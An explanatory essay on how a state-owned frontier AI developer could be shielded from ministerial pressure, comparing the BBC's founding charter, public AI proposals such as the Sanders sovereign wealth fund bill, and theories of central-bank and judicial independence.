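# Keeping a publicly owned frontier AI developer independent of the government of the day: what public broadcasters show

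## What a publicly owned AI developer is and why broadcasters are the comparison

A publicly owned frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, and that the state owns, controls through voting rights or has created by charter or statute. An organisation in which the state holds only a passive minority stake does not count. A publicly owned developer would owe its existence, and probably much of its income, to the state, while its staff made technical decisions in which ministers had a strong political interest. Public broadcasters such as the BBC have been in that position since the 1920s, and their long record shows how well they have stayed independent of the government of the day.

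Suppose a state-owned developer finishes training a model in February and a general election falls in May. The minister responsible wants it released in April, because a capable free assistant would be popular with voters. The safety staff want three more months, because their early tests showed that users could get the model to help with attacks on computer networks, and they do not yet trust the fix. The minister may also sincerely think that a delay would let foreign companies take the market.

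Whether to test for three months, as the staff demand, is a safety decision, which concerns the tests, safeguards or pauses a model must go through. Whether to release the model in April is a deployment decision, which concerns whether, when, to whom and with what limits a developer releases a model. Limiting the April release to hospitals would also be a deployment decision. In practice, each kind of decision constrains the other. A minister who can set the release date also determines how much testing there will be, even without any power over the tests themselves, so a guarantee of independence that covers only safety decisions gives little protection.

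### Forms of public ownership

The state can own a developer in several ways, which differ in how many people stand between a minister and a decision.

In a government department, officials act in the minister's name, and the minister answers to parliament for everything they do. The British Post Office worked this way in 1926, under a minister called the Postmaster-General. According to Hansard (1926), the official record of debates, Sir William Mitchell-Thomson presented the Post Office's budget to the House of Commons that July, and his account included a trial of about 20 motorcycles for country postmen. A minister who ran an AI developer this way would answer for every model release and would have the right to decide each one.

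A state company is a separate legal person with its own board, and the state owns its shares. The minister does not normally instruct the company's engineers but, as shareholder, can vote out the directors who employ them.

A chartered corporation such as the BBC has no shareholders. Its charter is the founding legal document that sets its purpose, powers and governance, and a board runs it within those terms. According to the London Museum's *How the Beeb came to be*, the government does not technically own the BBC, so a workable definition of public ownership has to include bodies the state has created as well as those it holds shares in. A body is usually called an arm's-length body when the state sets its purpose but leaves individual decisions to it.

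The least direct form of public ownership leaves the developer a private company and gives a public fund enough voting shares to steer it. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed this for the United States in 2026. Under his proposal, a seven-member commission would oversee a fund holding half the equity of the companies the bill covers.

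This order reflects legal distance from government, which can be a misleading guide to independence in practice. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders wants the commission to use its votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. An energetic commission with half the votes could interfere more than a minister who leaves a department's engineers alone. In theory a charter also brings extra independence, but the Institute for Government's *Chartered public bodies* describes relations with ministers that in practice differ little from those of bodies under ordinary statutes. Ministers appoint the chairs of several chartered bodies, and a framework agreement with the sponsoring department usually governs the rest of the relationship.

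### Political capture and democratic control

Political capture is the use of state power over a public body to serve those in office instead of the body's legal purpose. A parliament might pass a law requiring the developer to serve schools and hospitals first and to release no model that fails a published set of tests. This would not be capture, because members would have debated the law in the open, and it would apply to every model and bind the next government as well as this one. It would be capture if a minister ordered the developer to release a particular model in April because that date suited one party.

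British politicians made roughly this distinction when they designed the BBC. The Crawford Committee, which the government had appointed to plan the future of broadcasting, accepted that the state, through Parliament, "must retain the right of ultimate control", but held that the broadcaster should be free of "the continuing Ministerial guidance and direction which apply to Government offices".

Keeping to the line was awkward almost from the start. In March 1927 an MP asked Mitchell-Thomson to consider having the state's own printing works produce the *Radio Times*, the BBC's programme magazine. The minister, who had accounted for 20 motorcycles the summer before, replied that the Corporation was responsible and that he did not propose to intervene (Hansard, 1927). Two months later another MP complained that Mitchell-Thomson would not answer questions about the BBC at all. He said he would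 deal with broad policy, but conceded that such distinctions were "difficult to draw precisely in words" (Hansard, 17 May 1927).

These lines are no easier to draw for AI. A minister might delay a single release because an intelligence agency has learned that a hostile group plans to use the new model, and that order would serve the developer's purpose. A parliamentary majority can also pass a law in general terms whose only effect is to allow the release of one model before an election. Motive is hard to observe from outside, so it is more practical to test the procedure by asking whether the law gave the minister this power and whether the order and the reasons for it are public.

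A body that is independent in this sense still has to answer for what it does. In his lecture *We Need To Establish The Independence Of The BBC* (2025), James Harding, a former head of BBC News, welcomed the press's close watch on the corporation and argued that "accountability and scrutiny are different from control". A developer could publish its test results, send its head of safety before a parliamentary committee and take the blame for its mistakes without giving a minister a say over the April release.

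### Why broadcasters

A public broadcaster is a closer comparison than an independent central bank, though the central bank is perhaps the more familiar model and Harding himself appeals to the independence that the British government gave the Bank of England in 1997. A central bank's best-known decision is a single interest rate, set at scheduled meetings. A broadcaster's staff make expert judgements all day, most of them too small and too quick for a minister to review, and any of them may embarrass the government. The Crawford Committee used this as an argument for a public corporation, which would have "a freedom and flexibility which a Minister of State himself could scarcely exercise" in choosing performers and programmes. An AI developer's staff make much the same kind of judgement when they decide how a model should answer a question about the governing party's record.

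A publicly owned AI developer would also have similar political value to a public broadcaster. The BBC reaches 94% of British adults in an average month and is the country's most widely used source of news, according to *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's consultation paper on the BBC's next charter. Politicians have reason to care what such a body puts out, and the state that created it also decides how much the public pays for it. A widely used public AI model would also have a state founder, public money and a daily presence in voters' lives.

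The timing is also similar. Mitchell-Thomson told the Commons in November 1926 that broadcasting had gone from "a toy" to "a power" in four years, and he admitted that he could not foresee the next steps of the technology for which he had to design an institution. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has already applied the broadcasting model to AI, publishing a proposal for a "British AI Corporation" with a charter, a public mission and about £250 million to start with. The comparison has limits, since an unsafe AI model can do kinds of damage that a bad programme cannot.

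### From private company to chartered corporation

The BBC began in 1922 as a private business, the British Broadcasting Company. A group of electrical companies, including Marconi, formed it to create a market for their radio sets by giving people something to listen to, as the Science Museum Group's *The British Broadcasting Co Ltd* explains. Its income came from half of listeners' licence fees and a ten per cent royalty on receiver sales. Newspaper publishers, who feared the competition, successfully lobbied the Postmaster-General to keep news off the air until 7 pm and to make the company take it from the news agencies, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*. Outside interests could therefore influence the programmes of even a private broadcaster through the minister who issued its licence.

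That licence ran out on 31 December 1926. The Crawford Committee advised against renewing it or handing the service to any other body representing particular interests. Witnesses had suggested a board with seats for fields such as music, drama and manufacturing. The committee thought such members would have divided loyalties, and asked instead for independent people, "free of commitments". It proposed a public corporation to act as trustee for the national interest.

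The government agreed, and Mitchell-Thomson laid the terms before the Commons on 15 November 1926 (Hansard). The state would repay the company's shareholders at par, at a cost of about £71,500, and take over its plant and copyrights on 1 January 1927. Mitchell-Thomson would then transfer everything to the new British Broadcasting Corporation. John Reith would stay on as chief executive, and the governors intended to keep the existing staff. The charter would last ten years, and each governor would serve a five-year term.

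Mitchell-Thomson said he did not want the service to be a government department, let alone "a creature of the Executive", yet he kept large powers over it. Under the licence that accompanied the charter, the Postmaster-General could forbid the BBC to broadcast any item or class of material. Government departments could require it to carry their announcements, and the government could take over the service in a national emergency. Mitchell-Thomson also announced two bans that same day: the BBC could not express its own opinions on public policy, and it could not broadcast talks on political, religious or industrial controversy. The Crawford Committee had recommended some relaxation of the second ban.

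One critic in the debate, whose speech is also in Hansard, objected that the minister could revoke both the licence and the charter and would be sole judge of what counted as an emergency. The critic asked, in effect, how this was consistent with "the maximum of freedom". Mitchell-Thomson defended the arrangement by saying that any change in his instructions would "instantly become a matter of public comment and controversy". That restrains a government that minds the controversy, but it doesn't protect against informal pressure that never becomes an instruction.

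However, the Postmaster-General's reserved powers over the BBC did not include responsibility for the policy or content of its output, according to a wartime official account, MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*.

### Why a charter instead of a statute

The Crawford Committee had suggested creating the corporation either by Act of Parliament or by registration under the Companies Acts, and Mitchell-Thomson rejected both. The government would probably have had to hold shares in a registered company, and a company without share capital would lack "status and dignity". An Act was impractical because the courts tend to confine a statutory body to the exact words of its statute, so any change in its powers needs another Act. His greater objection was that the public would see a broadcaster created by an Act as "a creature of Parliament" and connect it with politics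 from the start.

A royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice through the Privy Council, avoided these difficulties. Mitchell-Thomson preferred the word "Corporation" to "Commission" because it sounded less like a product of statute. He formally requested the charter in the National Archives' *Letter to Lord Chancellor on the granting of a Royal Charter* (1926), writing that it would give the new body "prestige and influence".

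Most of this concerns appearances, but later defenders of the charter have given stronger reasons for it. A BBC witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can amend a charter line by line, as legislators can a bill. The Institute for Government adds that the Privy Council can alter a charter only if the body itself proposes the change and ministers approve it. *Government Publishes Plans for the Future of the BBC* (Prosser, 2005) reports that the British government considered an Act again in 2005 but rejected the idea, arguing that it would bring the BBC closer to both Government and Parliament.

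A charter protects a public body from backbenchers more effectively than from ministers. Usually only government ministers attend the Privy Council, which issues charters without a debate or a vote, and the body and the department generally settle the terms of any amendment in private. The BBC's charter has also had a fixed term, so the BBC has had to renegotiate the whole document every ten years or so. The government said in March 2026 that it would end this arrangement. Parliament can override any charter by passing an Act. openDemocracy has published a harsher verdict, that the charter of 1926 was "an obfuscation, a subterfuge" to cover continuing state control.

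The Media Reform Coalition's *Royal Charters and media independence* quotes a parliamentary inquiry that made the case for a statute in milder terms. The inquiry argued that passing an Act is more open and democratic, and that an Act can protect editorial independence more explicitly. The BBC's witness in Canada suspected that a broadcaster founded today would probably have a statute.

Whether an AI developer is founded by charter or by Act therefore matters less than who can change the founding document, and how publicly. An Act that Parliament can amend only by open vote gives stronger protection than a charter that a minister can rewrite in private talks with a board that needs its next budget. Drafters can also make a charter harder to amend. The charter that ministers used in 2014 to create the Press Recognition Panel, part of a new system of press regulation, requires a two-thirds majority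 in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish Parliament for any amendment.

### Four routes of influence

A government can use money, appointments, the founding law or informal pressure to get its way with an independent body without abolishing it. The British Broadcasting Challenge's *Rebuilding the BBC for Britain and the world*, a 2023 pamphlet by media academics and producers, identifies the first three at the BBC. Harding describes all four.

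Harding says that the prime minister and the chancellor ultimately decide the BBC's funding settlement, which fixes its income for several years. George Osborne, a former chancellor, reportedly told the BBC's leaders that he had been surprised to find this power essentially unchecked. A minister in dispute with a publicly owned AI developer could hold back the money for its next large training run.

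Appointments give a government influence more slowly. The prime minister in effect chooses the BBC's chair, and the government picks half of the board's non-executive directors. A minister who cannot order an April release might still appoint a chair who favours one. Rewriting the founding law gives more control, because whoever rewrites it can change the body's purpose or abolish the post of an official who refused.

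Ministers can put informal pressure on a broadcaster without any legal power to do so. In the summer of 2025 the BBC streamed a Glastonbury festival set in which the performers chanted for the death of the Israeli army. According to Harding, people inside the corporation were left in no doubt that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, wanted its chair to secure the director-general's resignation. Nandy's office insists she never explicitly asked for it.

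## Public AI developers that exist and those proposed

The strongest AI models of late 2026 come from private companies, and the best-known public developers have worked some way behind them. Most writing on how a state might own a frontier developer therefore consists of proposals. These usually cover who would own the developer and what it should do for the public. Few specify who would decide if a minister wanted to release a model and the safety staff wanted to wait.

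### Existing public developers

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which ETH Zurich runs. They released it in September 2025 and let anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used more than three times as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

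The Swiss government appoints the presidents of both universities, and parliament sets their funding in four-year blocks. A release is protected from ministers mainly by the ordinary independence of a university, which the Swiss constitution backs with a guarantee of academic freedom. That may be enough for a research model well behind the frontier, since a minister has little to gain from interfering with one. Publishing the weights adds some protection, because no later government can make the developer slant or withdraw the copies people already have. It also means the safety staff cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

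The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which built the Falcon models, is closer to political power. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, a body of the emirate's government. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took somewhat less computation than training Apertus. The institute's record is evidence that a state body can build large models. But Abu Dhabi is a hereditary monarchy where elections don't replace the government, so the record offers no evidence of how such a body would fare when a governing party wants a popular release before an election.

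Other governments have paid for computing power without founding a developer. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), which argues for public AI, mentions the American effort to build a National AI Research Resource that gives researchers access to computers and data, as well as early attempts in Britain and Sweden to organise national systems like ChatGPT. A state that only supplies computing power does not decide how AI systems are deployed, but it can still favour some projects when it allocates computer time.

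### Independence from companies

People who write about "public AI" mostly want independence from large technology companies. *An Alternative to Regulation* defines public AI as publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". A model that a minister directed every day would meet this definition. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, contrasts public AI with systems that serve only private profit and stresses open source and community-centred values.

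Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* cites the BBC as an example of good infrastructure, alongside railways, libraries and energy grids, and observes that it is hard to imagine Britain without the BBC. The paper warns that "a few publicly unaccountable Big Tech firms" will control AI. This worry is reasonable, but the paper's suggested remedy is more public control, and ministers directly run several of the institutions it admires.

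The researcher Brandon Jackson has worked out the institutional design in more detail than most. In a talk for Aspen Digital, he listed three features of public AI: public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. Independence is not on that list, but his Chatham House essay on a British AI Corporation calls for an institution that can "chart an independent path". Its charter would commit it to fairness, honesty and creativity. Seed money would give it time to experiment and fail, and after that most of its income would come from people using its products, with a minor share from the state. Jackson bases this funding model on the early BBC, which received a royalty on radio sets.

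Income from users would weaken a minister's most direct form of financial pressure, because the corporation would no longer depend on a grant that the minister could cut. But the government would still have other ways to influence it under Jackson's proposal. The corporation would get preferential access to public supercomputers only if it complied with its mission, and somebody in government would presumably judge whether it had. It would also compete for contracts to supply government departments, which a minister could withhold as punishment. Jackson does give the corporation one important power over deployment, which is to raise the price of a function that made society less fair, or to switch it off. A minister who favoured such a function would have reason to care who led the corporation, but Jackson does not say who would appoint its leaders.

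The proposed £250 million of seed money is also small. Jackson says it would pay for hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. Employing five hundred people at £150,000 each would cost £225 million over three years. The remaining £25 million would be very little for training a model near the frontier, even with cheap access to public machines. The plan seems better suited to a developer of useful public services than to a competitor of the largest companies. Jackson's main concern is trust, and he cites polling in which 18 per cent of the British public trusted technology companies to build AI responsibly and only 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. With so little trust in government, a public developer would have to persuade people that ministers did not control it.

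A laboratory owned jointly by several states would dilute the power of any one minister. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In a Chatham House essay collection (Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues, 2024), Elliot Jones discusses what a "CERN for AI" might address. Each CERN member state has one vote on the governing council, whatever it pays, and the council appoints the director-general. A British minister who wanted such a laboratory to release a model before a British election would need to persuade a majority of foreign governments, which hold their elections at different times. The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, suggested in 2023 that Britain start a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would study and test AI safety and advise British and international regulators.

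CERN's independence has probably been easier to keep because it makes almost nothing that a government would want to release quickly. The member countries of a jointly owned AI laboratory would all want early access to its best model, and they would disagree about which of them could use it for military work. The richest members pay the most, so one of them could threaten to leave. Joint ownership protects well against a minister facing an election, but much less against a demand that all the members share, such as releasing a model before a rival country does.

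### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is far more detailed than any of these plans. The Treasury would take half of every large AI company through a tax payable in shares, and a commission would vote those shares. The bill would not create a new laboratory.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, or what the bill calls AI services. The last category covers developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, a threshold Apertus falls just short of. A company with other business would have 90 days to separate out the AI part, and the tax would then apply only to that part.

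The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute that opposes the bill, notes in its analysis that the shares must be new ones. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, and an investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. If the company later issued shares to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. It would also have to match each class of share in proportion, so a founder could not keep control through shares with extra votes. The penalty for underpayment is calculated as though the tax rate were 60 per cent, so the government could become the majority owner of a company that tried to evade the tax.

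With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution that needed a majority, but it would need some private support to pass one. It might have more power over who sits on company boards. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill tells the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Many American companies give each board seat to the candidate with the most votes. Private shareholders rarely all vote and agree, so a single owner with half the votes could often fill every seat.

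The bill calls this body the Independent Commission for Democratic AI and places it inside the Treasury. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, but would have to choose each of them from a list that a congressional leader had drawn up:

| Seat | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate Majority Leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labour interests | Senate Majority Leader |
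| Management of public or pension funds | Speaker of the House |
| Experience with AI systems | Senate Majority Leader |
| Privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate Majority Leader |

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes these as lists of "bipartisan names". That overstates how bipartisan they are, because both leaders normally belong to their chamber's majority party. For five of the seats, they must consult the chair and the senior opposition member of a relevant committee, but they need not take the advice. For the seats of chair and vice-chair, they need not consult anyone. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name. It does limit each party to four commissioners.

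How well the lists worked would depend on who had won the last elections. If the President's opponents held the Senate, its leader could limit the President to a few unwelcome candidates for four of the seven seats, including the chair. If the President's party held both chambers, the President would choose from lists written by allies and could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

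Commissioners would serve five years. The bill does not stagger their terms, so if the first seven took office together, their terms would end together and one President might replace them all. The President could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and how much this protects commissioners would depend on the courts. The commission would pay its own costs out of the fund's assets and income. This would give it more financial independence than most public broadcasters have, since it would not have to ask the government for an operating budget each year.

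The proposal does much more to protect the commission from AI companies than from the President. Nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could join. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents could hold no shares in one, and commissioners could not work for one for five years after leaving. But no clause forbids the President or a cabinet secretary from telling the commission how to vote, and the commission must consult the Secretary of Labor, whom the President can dismiss at will, in managing the fund.

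The companies' own managers would still make most safety and deployment decisions, under boards that included the commission's directors. Those directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill protects them from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of the other shareholders' profits, so a director could vote to delay the April release for three more months of testing without risking a lawsuit from investors. But the bill does not rank the goals. A director who favoured an April release could cite fair competition or solvency just as easily, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the White House had suggested that position.

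The public would learn some of this afterwards, because the commission would publish every shareholder vote at least quarterly. It would also report once a year on the main positions its members had taken on company boards, leaving out confidential business information. But management or the board normally sets a release date without a shareholder vote, so the public might learn about the commission's part in that decision many months after the election, and in little detail.

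Another clause could make it harder for the commission to enforce caution. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete, so that a common owner can't turn rivals into a cartel. But if the commission made two competing developers hold back their next models until both had passed the same test, that would also coordinate their conduct, and a company that disliked the delay could challenge it in court.

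According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 and it went to committee the same day. The tracker records no later step. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, though the idea of sharing AI profits with the public had supporters inside the industry. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

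### Smaller stakes

President Donald Trump took up a looser version of the idea two weeks before the bill appeared. He told journalists aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", who would become partners of the companies, and that he would discuss the idea with their executives (Miami Herald, *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him saying the same day, 5 June, that such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing". He gave no figure and did not say who would vote the shares.

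*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from early July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund. Anthropic had not followed suit, and *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported a few days later that no talks about a stake in that company had taken place.

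*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told TIME on 28 September he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said the government's 10 per cent stake in Intel had made it about $60 billion.

A passive 5 per cent stake would not make OpenAI a publicly owned developer, but it would still be worth a lot. Sanders's office values the half-share his bill would transfer at $7 trillion, so 5 per cent of the same companies would be worth about $700 billion. A President who judges a shareholding by how much it has made would have his own reason to want the April release, and he could make this known without a seat on the board.

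### The dispute over ownership

Sanders makes two arguments for public ownership. The first is that the public should share in the proceeds of AI, because companies trained their models, mostly without paying, on books, songs, journalism and conversations that millions of people produced. The second is that a handful of executives now control decisions that affect everybody.

The two arguments could lead to different institutions. Sanders cites the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents, but these exist to save and distribute oil money. Norway's fund generally may not hold more than a tenth of the voting shares in any company, so its success is little evidence of how the state would behave with half. The companies that Sanders quotes in support also differ on what such a fund should do. According to the bill's opening findings, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every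 citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, while Anthropic proposed one that would also "shape the sector's behavior".

Sharing wealth can also conflict with public control. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, partly on direct payments. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a long safety pause at several companies cut the fund's value by a tenth for a year, the payment would fall by about $100 a person, and every voter would see it. A government that had promised those payments would have a strong financial motive to get models released. The BBC has never faced this pressure, because nobody receives a dividend from it.

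Donald Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the plan combines major government control with incentives to make sure the companies never fail. The bill partly addresses this by forbidding any use of the fund's money to rescue an insolvent AI company. Congress could still pay for a rescue from general taxation, and would be more tempted to if millions of people were expecting a cheque. The American Action Forum objects that the bill would slow the pace of innovation. Sanders would probably accept part of that, since he has said the public "must have the ability to slow it down".

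Another objection is that a government should not own part of an industry it regulates. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, argues that even a small stake would create a conflict of interest. For example, in the TIME interview in which he considered taking shares in OpenAI, Trump also threatened AI companies with unacceptable penalties if their agents broke into government websites. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by carrying out that threat against the company. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may themselves want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

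The referee argument is strongest where a general rule would be enough. A law requiring three months of testing before any release would bind private and public developers alike, and the state could pass it without owning a developer. The argument is weaker on the matters Jackson cares about. A regulator can forbid a harmful product, but it can't easily make a company build an unprofitable product for schools or hospitals, or show people a trustworthy alternative. A state that wants a public developer could separate the roles of owner and regulator by giving regulation to a body with no stake in the developer's income. It would still have to stop ministers from using their position as owner to rush the developer.

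## Why governments grant independence and why they take it back

Economists studying inflation worked out much of the theory of why a government would give power away. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can end up worse off by picking the best policy at every moment than by following a fixed rule.

Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. The government could promise never to pay for dams there, and anyone who believed the promise would build elsewhere. But people know that a sensible government will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because a promise that was right to make is no longer right to keep once the houses are there.

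Inflation works in a similar way. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment depends on whether prices rise faster than people expected:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is unemployment when inflation matches expectations, and λ is a positive number that measures how much unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. Suppose u* is 5 per cent and λ is 0.5, so each point of unexpected inflation cuts unemployment by half a point. Suppose the government thinks extra jobs are worth the extra inflation until inflation reaches 4 per cent. If it promises stable prices and people believe it, it can produce 4 per cent inflation and bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. But workers and firms can foresee this, so they build 4 per cent into their wage deals. The government then gets 4 per cent inflation with unemployment still at 5 per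 cent. If it had been unable to break its promise, it would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, inflation would settle at about 2 per cent under a banker who minded it twice as much. Rogoff's ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, because a banker who cared about nothing else would do too little for jobs after a shock such as a jump in the oil price.

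A publicly owned AI developer could have its own flood-plain problem. Its managers know a minister is unlikely to scrap a finished model that cost hundreds of millions of pounds to train. Once the model exists, releasing it with known faults might do more good than throwing it away. The managers therefore have less reason to spend time on safety early in training. If they believed the state would hold back any model that failed its tests, they would build models differently, and the state would rarely have to carry out the threat.

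As Kydland and Prescott stress, nobody in these examples is short-sighted. In *Why Do Institutions Matter*, Lohmann (2003) distinguishes time inconsistency from the problem that elections create. Even a benevolent dictator would face time inconsistency, but elected politicians also have a motive to stimulate the economy just before a vote. The minister who wants a model out in April, before a May election, is mostly responding to the election.

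### A release decision in numbers

Suppose the April release is worth 10 units to ministers before the election. The expected harm is 15 units, mostly from attacks on computer networks later in the year. Ministers count this harm at half its size because it falls after the vote, so they weigh 10 against 7.5 and release the model. A board that counts the harm in full weighs 10 against 15 and refuses.

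Ministers can still get their way after handing the decision to such a board, by dismissing its chair, rushing a law through parliament or withholding money. Each has a cost of override, which is what a government loses in time, votes, lawsuits or reputation when it forces a decision on an independent body. The early release leaves ministers 2.5 units better off, so they will override the board only if they would lose less than that by doing so. Independence can therefore work even when the law leaves ministers a way round it, as long as they would lose more than they gained by using it.

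If the benefit stays at 10 and the harm varies, the board refuses every release with a harm above 10. Ministers acting alone would refuse only when the harm was above 20. The cost of override determines what happens in between:

| Cost of override | Harmful releases that ministers would still force |
|---|---|
| 0 | Those with a harm between 10 and 20 |
| 2.5 | Those with a harm between 10 and 15 |
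| 5 | None |

The developer needs more protection when ministers have more to gain politically from a release. If the election were close and the release were worth 30 units to ministers, they would have to lose 15 units by overriding the developer for the charter to stop every harmful release. A charter that works well in a quiet year could fail in the month before a close election.

The example also assumes that the board has estimated the harm correctly. If the true figure were 6, ministers would be right to force the release. They might also have secret intelligence that hospitals were about to be attacked and needed the model to defend themselves. An infinite cost of override would stop ministers from overriding the board in these cases too. Lohmann's earlier paper, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, addresses this problem by letting the government dismiss its central banker at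 a cost. The banker then resists ordinary pressure but gives way after an extreme shock.

Outsiders may also find it hard to see when a board has given way. Suppose a full release is worth 2.5 units to ministers and they would lose only 1 by overriding the board, which leaves them 1.5 ahead. The board knows this and offers to release the model to 60 per cent of users at once. If the benefit and the harm both shrink in proportion, this offer is also worth 1.5 to ministers, so they have no reason to override the board. They have dismissed nobody and signed no order, but most users have the untested model. Lohmann describes central bankers who behave like this, conceding just enough to avoid dismissal. A record with no overrides is therefore weak evidence of independence. The partial release may also do more than 60 per cent of the harm, because one skilled attacker among those users could do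 most of the damage that a full release would.

### Who makes an override expensive

Rogoff (2021) recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that when he first tried to publish his 1985 paper, referees objected that an independent central bank was only a "superficial veil" that a government could remove whenever it liked. He answers that frictions and barriers to interference may be enough to make independence meaningful.

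Lohmann attributes those barriers to the audiences watching the government. Voters may punish a government that dismisses a central banker, because the dismissal will be front-page news, but few of them can judge whether it had a good reason. Academic economists and bankers can judge the reason, but they are too few to swing an election. A well-designed institution needs both audiences. Mitchell-Thomson was relying on something similar in 1926 when he told the Commons that any change in his instructions to the BBC would cause public controversy.

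Lohmann's main example is the Bundesbank, the German central bank. Regional governments appointed most of its council, and the chamber of parliament they controlled had to agree to changes in the bank's law. These governments paid little attention to inflation, but they closely guarded their power to appoint council members. The federal government still got most of the changes it wanted in 1957 and 1992, after delays and some political damage. Lohmann warns that a country that copies another's central bank law does not also get the audiences that made the law work.

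Financial markets also help protect a central bank's independence. If a minister bullies the bank into cutting interest rates, investors can demand a higher return on government debt the same day. A minister who made an AI developer drop a safeguard would face no such quick response. The harm might not appear for months, and even then it could be hard to trace to that decision. Security researchers and the hospitals and companies that depended on the developer's models would probably watch it most closely, but they could object only if they knew the safeguard had been removed.

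Audiences can also lose interest in independence, which makes it politically easier for governments to take it back. Rogoff argues that independent central banks helped to bring inflation so low that many people forgot why they needed them. By 2019 the banks were under attack from right and left. Donald Trump criticised the Federal Reserve for keeping interest rates too high, while Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British Labour Party, had called for central-bank money to finance public investment. An AI safety board might lose support even sooner, because the delays it caused would be more visible than the disasters it prevented.

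### Governments that expect to lose

A government that is winning elections has little obvious reason to make it harder for itself to interfere. Ramseyer (1994) proposed in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* that politicians favour independent judges when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them, but prefer judges they can control if they expect to stay in office.

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, calls this insurance. The people who write a constitution create a strong court when the probability of losing office, multiplied by the harm they would then suffer, is greater than the harm of living with independent judges. If a hostile successor unrestrained by a court would do them 10 units of harm, and independent judges would do them 4, they gain from creating a strong court once the chance of defeat passes 40 per cent.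 Ginsburg compared 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found stronger and more independent courts where no party dominated the legislature. That fits the theory, but the sample is small, and a divided legislature differs from a dominated one in other ways that could affect court design.

A later government can revoke independence that was granted as insurance. Ginsburg answers that constitutions are hard to amend. A broadcaster's charter or an ordinary Act is usually much easier to change, so this kind of insurance would protect an AI developer only if its independence were already hard to override. In *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001) offer another answer by treating politics as a repeated game between parties that alternate in office. Each party can leave the judges alone while it governs, expecting its rival to do the same. They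 also discuss why politicians treat other elite officials differently from judges, which is a reason for caution in applying the theory to a broadcaster or an AI developer.

In some countries, electoral competition may even make governments less willing to accept independent courts. *Judges and Politicians*, a study of where judicial independence comes from, argues that in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, weak governments need obedient courts more than strong ones do. Leaders who fear prison if they lose an election may prefer courts that help them stay in power to independent courts that might protect them afterwards.

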